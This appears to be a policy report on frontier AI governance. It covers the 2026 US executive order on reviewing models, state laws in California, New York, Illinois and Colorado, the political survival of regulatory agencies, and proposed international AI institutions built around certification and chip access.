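In June 2026, Trump signed an order on government reviews of frontier models after reports that such models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. The White House had planned to sign a version on 21 May but postponed the ceremony for fear of harming American competitiveness. Trump signed the final version 12 days after that date. The first version gave the government 90 days with each model and the final one up to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

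The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the framework. It also told them to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models the framework covers. Officials roughly met the deadline. The framework was final by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October it was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or who had seen it.

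The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute. Yet the government began restricting models before the framework existed. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the administration had already revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

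If that is right, informal pressure worked within 24 days of the order, faster than almost any rule could have. But outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally, and a company that refuses has no published standard to cite.

### State laws on frontier developers

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm publication *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Colorado's law, included for comparison, regulates decisions about people and does not target frontier models.

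| Law | Introduced | Signed | First duties | Introduction to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Early 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Up to 2 years |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 2024 | May 2024 | None; replacement due January 2027 | Almost 33 months, if the replacement starts on time |

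The Illinois figure is the least certain. The bill's number dates from early 2025, but legislators there often put new text into an old bill, so they may have started on the AI provisions later. The audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law.

The 12-month figure for California also leaves out an earlier attempt. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024 that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California therefore took almost two years from that first bill to put any duties on frontier developers. SB 53 took effect only three months after Newsom signed it, which was feasible because several of the companies already published their own safety frameworks.

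New York's 22 months are close to the 25 months the US consumer bureau took from proposal to opening. By then the bureau was a working agency, while New York will have reporting duties for a few companies. A targeted law that has to go through a legislature may save very little time compared with a new regulator that has strong political support.

Colorado's broad law against discrimination by AI passed quickly but never took effect. The legislature passed it in May 2024, about a month after its introduction. The duties were due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to June. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case, as Pillsbury (2026) notes. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

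The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower, but it still covers decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education and health care. A business must tell people when it uses AI in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain why and must tell them how to ask for a human review (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). Until 2030, businesses will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act.

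Even this version may start slowly. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date. But in October the attorney general's detailed rules were only an interim draft, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The US Chamber of Commerce replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties.

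Colorado's law, like the EU's postponed duties on high-risk uses, applies to many businesses in unrelated fields, while California's applies to a few companies that do similar work. Colorado also regulates how businesses use AI, while California mostly asks developers to disclose what they do. These two differences probably explain much of the gap in speed.

### What the quick measures have in common

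The quick measures that bind anyone all used existing legal authority, so none had to wait for a legislature. The FCC used its 1991 statute, BIS used a 2018 export control law, and China's regulator used laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

But OSHA had legal authority for its ordinary standards too, so authority alone can't explain the difference. The other agencies could also skip or postpone most of the procedure that slowed OSHA down. The FCC was interpreting an existing ban, which requires much less procedure than writing a new one. US export law exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect. Chinese regulators have little reason to fear that a court will strike down their rules.

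The FCC's record supports this explanation. In August 2024 it proposed a new rule that would make callers disclose their use of AI, and a year later it had still not adopted the rule. When it could reinterpret an old rule on almost the same subject, it responded in 18 days. The other quick measures are well known partly because they were quick, so we can't infer from them how long a typical AI rule takes.

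This is a problem for people who want fast rules on frontier AI. No US agency has a duty to supervise the training of frontier models, so there is no existing ban for a regulator to reinterpret. Export law lets BIS control who gets the chips, but it gives BIS no general power to make an American developer test a model before release. That is presumably one reason the White House had to settle for a voluntary scheme.

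### What speed costs

Rules that depend on a number can go out of date quickly. The November chip rule applies when the chips in a data centre total more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, or 330 of the later B200. As chips improve, the rule will apply to smaller and smaller groups of them unless BIS raises the threshold.

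Companies can also design products to stay just below a threshold. After the first chip rules in October 2022, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower chip-to-chip connections, and BIS took a year to close the gap. At the same time, BIS extended its licence requirement for chipmaking equipment, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. An agency that can write rules in days can also fix them quickly, but only after it notices the problem.

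California's threshold has the opposite weakness. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but as training methods improve, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with fewer. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised California to use computing power as a first filter, combine it with tests of what models can do, and have a capable body update the definition. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. The White House's classified test measures hacking ability directly, so better training methods would not make it obsolete in the same way. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a mandatory scheme could be built on this test. But developers can't plan around the test's threshold because it is secret.

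OSHA's history suggests that rules become outdated when nobody has the job of updating them. Congress gave the agency two years after its founding to adopt existing industry standards without public comment, so it quickly acquired a large rulebook. Four decades later, GAO found that OSHA had never changed the vast majority of those standards, despite great advances in machinery and equipment.

Legal challenges can take more time than a quick rule saves. OSHA's vaccination standard lasted only 82 days, and Colorado replaced its law while xAI's suit was pending. The robocall ruling is also vulnerable, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in a case about unwanted faxes, that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 statute. A judge could therefore disagree that a cloned voice is "artificial". That seems unlikely, since the word fits so well, but a regulator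 that stretched an old law further would be more likely to lose in court.

Quick national rules also have limited reach abroad. The FCC can punish an American telephone company much more easily than a caller overseas, and New York can do little to a Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. The chip rule reaches much further because the most advanced chips depend on American technology, but BIS still had to add licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. The rule also limits how much computing power Chinese developers can get, but it doesn't require them to do anything about safety. The secret US framework may even obstruct oversight elsewhere by preventing companies from sharing their models with other governments for testing, though Conner could not tell whether it does.

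Finally, officials can often undo a quick measure as easily as they adopted it. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and the new administration dropped it two days before the deadline. A change of president explains that reversal, but policy also moved back and forth under the same president. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Thirty-eight days later BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began reviewing applications case by case. Ten months after that, it tightened the rules on renting chips.

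Statutes are harder to repeal, but Congress can *preempt* state laws, meaning that a national law overrides state or local laws on the same matter. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that this could have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the Illinois governor had not yet signed that state's bill. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those protections, and that state attorneys general could still have enforced them. But the draft's own duties on developers would also have expired after three years. The current federal bills would leave stronger state laws alone, though a later Congress could still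 override them.

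## How do elections shape which institutions are built and which survive?

Officials who can cancel a predecessor's rule in a day know that their successors can cancel theirs just as quickly. A leader who wants a policy to last might build an institution to protect it, but elections discourage this. Suppose a president signs a law creating an AI regulator in the first year of a four-year term. Companies complain about the costs at once, and the government has to find money for staff in its next budget. If the regulator develops at the pace of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it takes its first enforcement action two years later, with an election approaching. Its main benefit may be to prevent an accident in the following decade. By then, another president may be taking the credit or may have abolished the regulator.

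In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, De Figueiredo (2001) quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a new leader often sees undoing a predecessor's work as "the best proof he can give of his capacity and desert". Political scientists have since studied whether voters ignore preparation and how often successors abolish what they inherit.

### Do voters reward preparation?

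The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending that would have reduced the damage. They compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes in more than 3,000 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In simplified form, their model was:

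vote = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote + county effect + year effect

The vote is the percentage of a county's presidential vote that went to the party holding the White House. The county effect captures permanent differences between counties, such as a coast that often floods, and the year effect captures national conditions. Damage and both kinds of spending are each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person over the three years before the election.

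In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county (0.454 × ln(11/2)), or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The coefficient on preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government still spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for past projects, so if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones, the next project would save less.

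The word "myopic" in the title fits the results less well. Short-sighted voters should care most about spending just before an election, but the results were similar when the study counted only the final year. Voters also ignored projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason either. The results seemed to depend on who got the money. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. An AI regulator would not pay individuals directly, so even patient voters might give its founders little credit.

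Other researchers doubt that such studies can show voters to be irrational. Many of the studies examine how people vote after events that no politician controls, such as droughts and floods. The political scientists Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that sensible voters might respond to these events too, because a flood reveals how well the government had prepared. This criticism applies less to Healy and Malhotra, who measured responses to spending as well as to disasters. But the voters they studied may also have been sensible, since people can see relief arrive but not the damage that a flood wall prevented.

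If the problem is missing information, governments may be able to fix it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among those given no extra information, the median respondent put 48% into preparedness. Respondents who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more on average. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Politicians were therefore much less willing to prepare than the people in the survey, though the survey money was hypothetical, and dividing it is easier than changing how one votes.

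Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through a disaster were no keener on preparedness than other people, which suggests that an AI accident may not create lasting demand for a regulator. Voters may be angry and demand compensation without becoming more interested in prevention.

Polls suggest that voters may support action on AI now. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

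A politician could reasonably conclude that passing an AI law would be popular well before the law had prevented anything. That would remove part of the electoral problem, because the reward would come when the law was signed. But voters would reward a targeted measure at least as much as a new regulator, and a weak law as much as a strong one, since few of them will read either. These questions also didn't cover whether people would switch parties over AI.

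### When governments have paid early

Governments sometimes impose costs long before the benefits arrive. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, compares pension reforms in the United States and Britain, where both governments expected costs to rise as their populations aged. A 1977 US reform under President Jimmy Carter raised taxes by more than 0.4% of GDP a year in its first four years. A 1983 reform under Ronald Reagan imposed tax increases and benefit cuts worth more than 0.5% of GDP through 1989, and was supposed to keep the system solvent until 2060. Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform in Britain cut pensions far more deeply, but most of the losses came later, and the cuts to earnings-related pensions did not take full effect until 2010.

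Fear of losing elections doesn't easily explain this. Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and could have survived some unpopularity, while the American reforms had to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature. Jacobs thinks the explanation is organised interests, such as business groups and unions, which follow policy much further ahead than most voters do. These groups would rather shift a long-term cost onto others than pay to reduce it, but they accept early costs when political institutions make that shift difficult, as American institutions did.

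Jacobs extends the argument to Canada and Germany in a later book, *Governing for the Long Term*. Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand policy scholar, summarises it as three conditions in the text of a lecture at American University. Politicians must be electorally safe enough to survive the early costs, expect large returns to society, and have the institutional capacity to carry the policy through. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* finds a similar pattern in climate policy. Proportional electoral systems made politicians safer, and governments that negotiated regularly with industry could compensate the losers.

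The American pension reforms are not as good a model as they look. In 1983 the retirement fund was within months of being unable to pay benefits on time, so Congress was responding to an emergency as well as investing in the future. The long-term forecast was also wrong. By 2025 official projections showed the fund running short in the early 2030s, almost thirty years earlier than forecast.

Forecasting is even harder for AI. A government can count the people who will reach retirement age in twenty years, but it can't count the accidents a regulator would prevent, so legislators will find it easy to doubt the benefit. The prospects for winning over organised interests look more promising. AI developers already face laws in several states, and they might accept the costs of a federal regulator if they would be regulated anyway. They would have less reason to agree if Congress overrode the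 state laws first.

### Opponents help to design agencies

A majority that wants a new agency can rarely design it alone. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 essay that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the essay, summarizes his argument.

Supporters of an agency know they may lose the next election. They protect it by writing detailed instructions into law, limiting the number of political appointees and hiring professionals who will resist interference. These protections make the agency rigid, and its supporters would not choose them if they expected to stay in power. Opponents want an agency that achieves little. Supporters usually need some of their votes, so opponents demand long consultations, rights of appeal, formal impact assessments for every decision and appointments that politicians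 can control. Presidents then add their own controls.

One of Moe's examples is OSHA, the workplace safety agency, which takes more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Unions had insisted on provisions that would force it to act. Business groups could not prevent its creation in 1970, but they won a divided structure that made it easier to obstruct. A separate institute does much of the research on hazards, and an independent commission hears employers' appeals. A prediction of how an American AI regulator will perform should therefore consider its appeal rights and required assessments as closely as its powers.

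Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, compares Moe's theory with one by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. In their account, the House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one but still fail to agree, because each expects the others to change it later. Fixed procedures solve this by making their promises more believable. Legislators therefore constrain future policymaking to reach an agreement, whereas in Moe's theory they do it to protect a victory from whoever wins power next.

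A weakness of both theories is that a new majority can pass laws that remove the protections. This is difficult in the American system, where a repeal normally has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, one majority can repeal almost anything, so these protections offer little security. Lewis notes that politicians there can instead deliver benefits early and spread them widely, so that many people will defend the policy.

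De Figueiredo questions whether fear of losing always leads parties to protect their agencies in this way. He models two groups that repeatedly compete for power and choose whether to dismantle each other's programmes. If each expects to be out of office about half the time, each has a reason to leave the other's programmes alone in return for the same treatment. If one group nearly always wins, only the weaker group protects the programmes it creates during its rare spells in power. On this reasoning, an AI regulator with real support in both parties might need less legal protection than one created by a party-line vote. Mutual restraint also depends on each party remembering what it gains from the arrangement, which is hard to expect in present-day Washington.

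### How many agencies survive?

Federal agencies end more often than many writers on American government once assumed. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 had ended, but he compared lists from 1923 and 1973, which left out every agency that opened and closed between those dates. Estimates of how long treaty talks take have the same flaw if they count only the treaties that governments signed.

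Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, though the article prints 62%. He measured the risk with a *hazard rate*, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies reach age five and four end before age six, the hazard rate for that year is 4%. The average in Lewis's data was close to this, with 251 agencies ending over 6,477 agency-years. If the rate had stayed constant, half of new agencies would have ended within about 18 years.

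Lewis used the same kind of model that Moser and Rose used for trade talks. Raising e to the power of a coefficient shows how much each condition multiplies the hazard rate:

| Condition | Coefficient | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's founding | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| One party holds the White House and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| War | 0.96 | 2.6 |
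| Agency created by statute instead of executive action | −0.73 | 0.5 |

Agencies were most at risk when one party created them while controlling both branches and the other party later controlled both. The article reports a combined increase of 236% in the hazard, apparently by adding separate percentages. The effects multiply in this model, so the printed coefficients give a hazard about 4.9 times as high (e^(−0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75)). But that figure uses divided government with a friendly president as its baseline. Compared with an agency whose founding party still controls both branches, the hazard is about 2.8 times as high, which better measures the effect of turnover alone.

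Ending an agency did not usually end its work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Republicans who won Congress in 1994 closed the National Biological Service and the Bureau of Mines. Most of the Service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, but most of the Bureau's functions disappeared. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it closed completely, or if its name, location and functions all changed. His 59% therefore overstates how often the government stopped doing the work.

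In his 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies with protection from the president lasted longer than others. Such protection includes fixed terms for leaders and limits on how many board members can come from one party. He argues that agencies with less presidential control make decisions closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. Congress may also give the strongest protection to the agencies it already values most, in which case the protection would explain only part of their longer survival.

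Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed rose to a peak about five years after its creation. The traditional view was that a new agency is most vulnerable at birth and grows steadily safer as it gains allies. They argue that because closing an agency is hard to reverse and often expensive in the short run, politicians wait to see how it performs, and they learn mostly from rare, embarrassing failures. The risk was lower under divided government and when the budget deficit was high, even though politicians often justify closures as a way to save money.

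British evidence suggests that a new minister can threaten an agency's survival as much as a new governing party can. *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), by Oliver James and colleagues, examines the executive agencies that carried out much of the work of UK departments from 1989 to 2012. Ministers can usually create or close these agencies without a statute. The study found that ministers seeking to make their mark tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk of closure. An AI body would attract media attention, so it might be closed even if it performed well.

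### What happened to three institutions

Canada tried to create an AI regulator but ran out of time. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and allowed for an AI and Data Commissioner inside the industry ministry. Critics objected that the bill left most of the important details to later regulations, and that the commissioner would work for the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The government proposed extensive amendments in late 2023, but the bill was still in committee when Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. He had Parliament suspended the same day, which killed every unpassed government bill.

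The bill had been before Parliament for almost 31 months. Trudeau's party then won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, but the change of leader was enough to shift its policy. The new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, chose not to revive the bill as it stood and promised to put less emphasis on regulation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up without a statute in November 2024, remained open after Trudeau left office. It had no regulatory power, so Carney's government had little reason to close it.

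The US AI Safety Institute also survived a change of government. President Joe Biden's administration founded it by executive action in 2023, and in June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He described it as industry's main contact in government for testing, and gave priority to cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and risks from foreign AI systems. He also wanted it to resist foreign regulation he considered burdensome to American companies. Its testers kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre has since changed its name again.

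Lewis would probably not have counted the institute as ended in 2025, since it stayed inside NIST. But its purpose had changed, which survival rates don't measure. Executive action allowed the government to found the institute quickly and to redirect it just as quickly. If Congress wrote the centre into law, Lewis's estimate suggests that its risk of being ended in any given year might fall by about half. This assumes that the centre would otherwise resemble the statutory agencies in his data, many of which probably had stronger supporters from the start.

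The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had much better protection, with a statute and its own income from the Federal Reserve. But Democrats had created it while they controlled both branches, and in January 2025 Republicans controlled both, which is the most dangerous combination in Lewis's study. Trump dismissed the director on 1 February. A week later the new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and said he would not request the next instalment of the bureau's funding. The bureau also dropped a lawsuit against Capital One, the target of its first enforcement action, in 2012.

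In April 2025 the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Courts kept most of those dismissals from taking effect that year. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, from 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. It did so in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

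The bureau's founders protected its funding from Congress but did not consider that a director might decline to request it. They also expected the director to be hard to dismiss, but the Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020. An AI regulator could avoid the first mistake with a law that paid it a fixed sum automatically, though no law could guarantee that its leaders would want to use the money.

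The statute still gave employees and unions something to enforce in court, and abolishing the bureau would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. A future director could rebuild it under the same law, whereas supporters of a closed agency would have to get a new law through Congress.

### The American calendar after the midterms

Voters chose a new House and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026, but the old Congress can still pass the federal AI bills until its term ends. After that, committees will have to vote again even on bills they have already approved, such as Obernolte's on the AI centre.

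| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse |
| 7 May 2027 | Last date for a law with an 18-month delay to start by the next election |
| 7 November 2028 | Election for president, the House and a third of the Senate |
| 20 January 2029 | A new president takes office, since Trump cannot run again |

A sponsor who wants results before the next presidential election has little time. If Congress created an AI regulator in July 2027 and it moved at the consumer bureau's pace, it would open in July 2028, four months before the election. It would take its first enforcement action in July 2029, under a president who had not signed the law. If the SAFE AI Act also passed in July 2027, most of its duties would begin just as the new president took office, so the new appointees would decide how firmly to enforce them.

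Trump will not be on the ballot in 2028, so he has less to fear from voters who dislike the early costs. He also has less to gain, because someone else would get the credit for the regulator's successes. House members are up for election that November and could claim credit for passing the law, but they would have hardly any results to show.

Sponsors could reduce the risk by recruiting more Republicans and Democrats before the vote, even if that means accepting some of the awkward procedures that Moe describes. A regulator founded in 2027 would reach the age at which agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's data were most at risk of termination around 2032, a presidential election year.

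## What could an international AI body do that national rules cannot?

Even a national regulator that is well protected from elections has no right to inspect a laboratory in another country. If the United States made its developers slow down for safety, it would have to judge from satellites, spies and published results whether China was doing the same, and it could lose its lead if it guessed wrong. Worries about American competitiveness have already led the White House to postpone even its voluntary reviews of new models.

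Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the geopolitical rewards of fast AI development might make governments reluctant to regulate it adequately, and that the world might eventually need agreements with a way to monitor compliance. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that would benefit if any rules they faced also bound their foreign competitors.

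A simple game shows what monitoring could achieve. States A and B each choose whether to restrain their developers or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A does better by holding back only if p is above one half. Both states would prefer to hold back together, but each will race if it thinks the other probably will. Inspectors could solve this problem by reporting what they find, because a report that B is holding back would raise p.

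The problem is harder if a state gains most by racing while its rival holds back. If a lone racer gets 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3p to A and restraint is worth only 3p, so A does better by racing whatever it believes about B. Inspection then helps only if violations are punished. If inspectors detect a violation with probability d and other states respond with a penalty F, restraint is the better choice only when d × F is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty would need to be greater than 2.

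The numbers are invented, but governments do seem to disagree about which game they are playing. A government that expects a country racing alone to lose control of its AI will think it is in the first game, while one that expects that country to gain lasting military superiority will think it is in the second. An international body could therefore help by studying the risks, checking compliance or organising penalties, each of which would require more from its members than the one before.

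National rules have some influence abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the EU's data protection law affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. But that influence depends on companies wanting to sell to Europeans, and it does not let anyone see what a rival government's developers are training.

### Four institutions and what they would ask of members

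Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. They leave open whether governments should found new bodies or extend existing ones.

| Institution | Precedent | Main work | What members would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel (IPCC) | Assess the evidence on AI | Money, experts' time and some control over the official account of the risks |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO) and the IAEA | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The freedom to choose looser rules and, if there are inspections, some secrecy |
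| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, a vaccine partnership | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Money and, for the leading states, part of their technological lead |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Do safety research on a large scale | Money, researchers and access to companies' most valuable models |

The commission would require the least of governments, but it would have much less science to work with than the IPCC, whose assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Governments approve the IPCC's key documents line by line, which gives the text authority but lets politicians bargain over it. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political membership would build consensus effectively, and suggest that smaller expert panels might keep up better with AI.

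How much a governance organisation would ask of countries depends on how it checks compliance. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report on themselves. ICAO audits each country's regulators, and IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The more intrusive the check, the harder it is to get governments to agree to it. Standards also take a long time to negotiate, so Ho and colleagues suggest that a few leading AI states might deal with urgent risks first. But other countries may then be less willing to join, because they did not help write the rules.

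The collaborative could encourage countries to accept the rules by offering its technology only to those that do. But a general-purpose system that helps a country's hospitals may also help its army, so sharing it generously could spread the capabilities the rules were supposed to contain.

The safety project's main difficulty is that researchers with close access to a model could learn how to copy it. They can design many safety tests with the same access as an ordinary customer, but to study a model's inner workings they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An older, less sensitive model may be good enough for that. Shared safety research could also increase the overall risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can have this effect because it encourages states to deploy less mature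 systems sooner. A safety project would probably do more good if its members had also agreed on some limits.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues work out one kind of governance organisation in detail. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them, while the country's own regulator licensed and inspected the companies. In their example, national regulators would license the following:

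- any model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing to train models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from those countries, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Governments usually need the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave it to others. Under such laws, the punishment would be automatic unless a government changed its law. Aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can bar their airlines from operating in the United States.

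Members would give up the right to regulate more loosely than the standard and to trade freely with countries that do. They would keep most of their secrets, because foreigners would not inspect their companies unless a government asked for help. The United States and China might find this easier to accept than an inspectorate, but each would have to trust the other's regulator. An auditor who had seen only China's laws and its regulators' work would reassure Washington less than one who had been inside the data centres.

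The trade penalty would also work best against the countries that matter least. Other states could stop importing from a small country that failed its audit, but they could hardly exclude every product made with American or Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, others could follow, and that border controls designed for physical goods would have to change to deal with software.

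They were also optimistic about timing. They wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, but the UN later needed 11 months to settle the terms of a panel that only writes reports. They did say that the computing threshold would need adjusting, and it has quickly become dated. California's 2025 law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times their threshold.

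### Chips as the reward for joining

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, connects four institutions and makes access to advanced chips the main reason to take part in each:

- **National regulation of frontier training.** Companies would tell the government before a large training run and later submit a risk assessment. They might eventually need its approval, and so would give up the freedom to train in secret.
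- **An International AI Agency.** It would harmonise national standards, monitor compliance remotely and eventually audit the largest data centres. Members would have to let outsiders check on them.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. Chip-producing countries would give up some sales.
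- **A US-led partnership to build frontier AI.** Allied governments and companies would share the cost of the largest training runs. The United States would give up sole control, and companies would eventually fold their own projects into the joint one.

Chips suit this role because so few companies make them. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. Countries also can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

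Belfield expects the agency would probably start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. China's absence would make the agency easier to found, but members would learn only about one another's developers and would still have to guess about China's. China might also see the chip agreement as a way to preserve American dominance. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of nuclear energy in 1946 because it saw that plan the same way.

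Belfield replies that existing export controls already kept the best chips from China, and the agreement would at least give China a way to earn them. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Washington is willing to consider some of these sales anyway. As Washington allows more sales of advanced chips to China for commercial or diplomatic reasons, it has less to offer in return for inspections.

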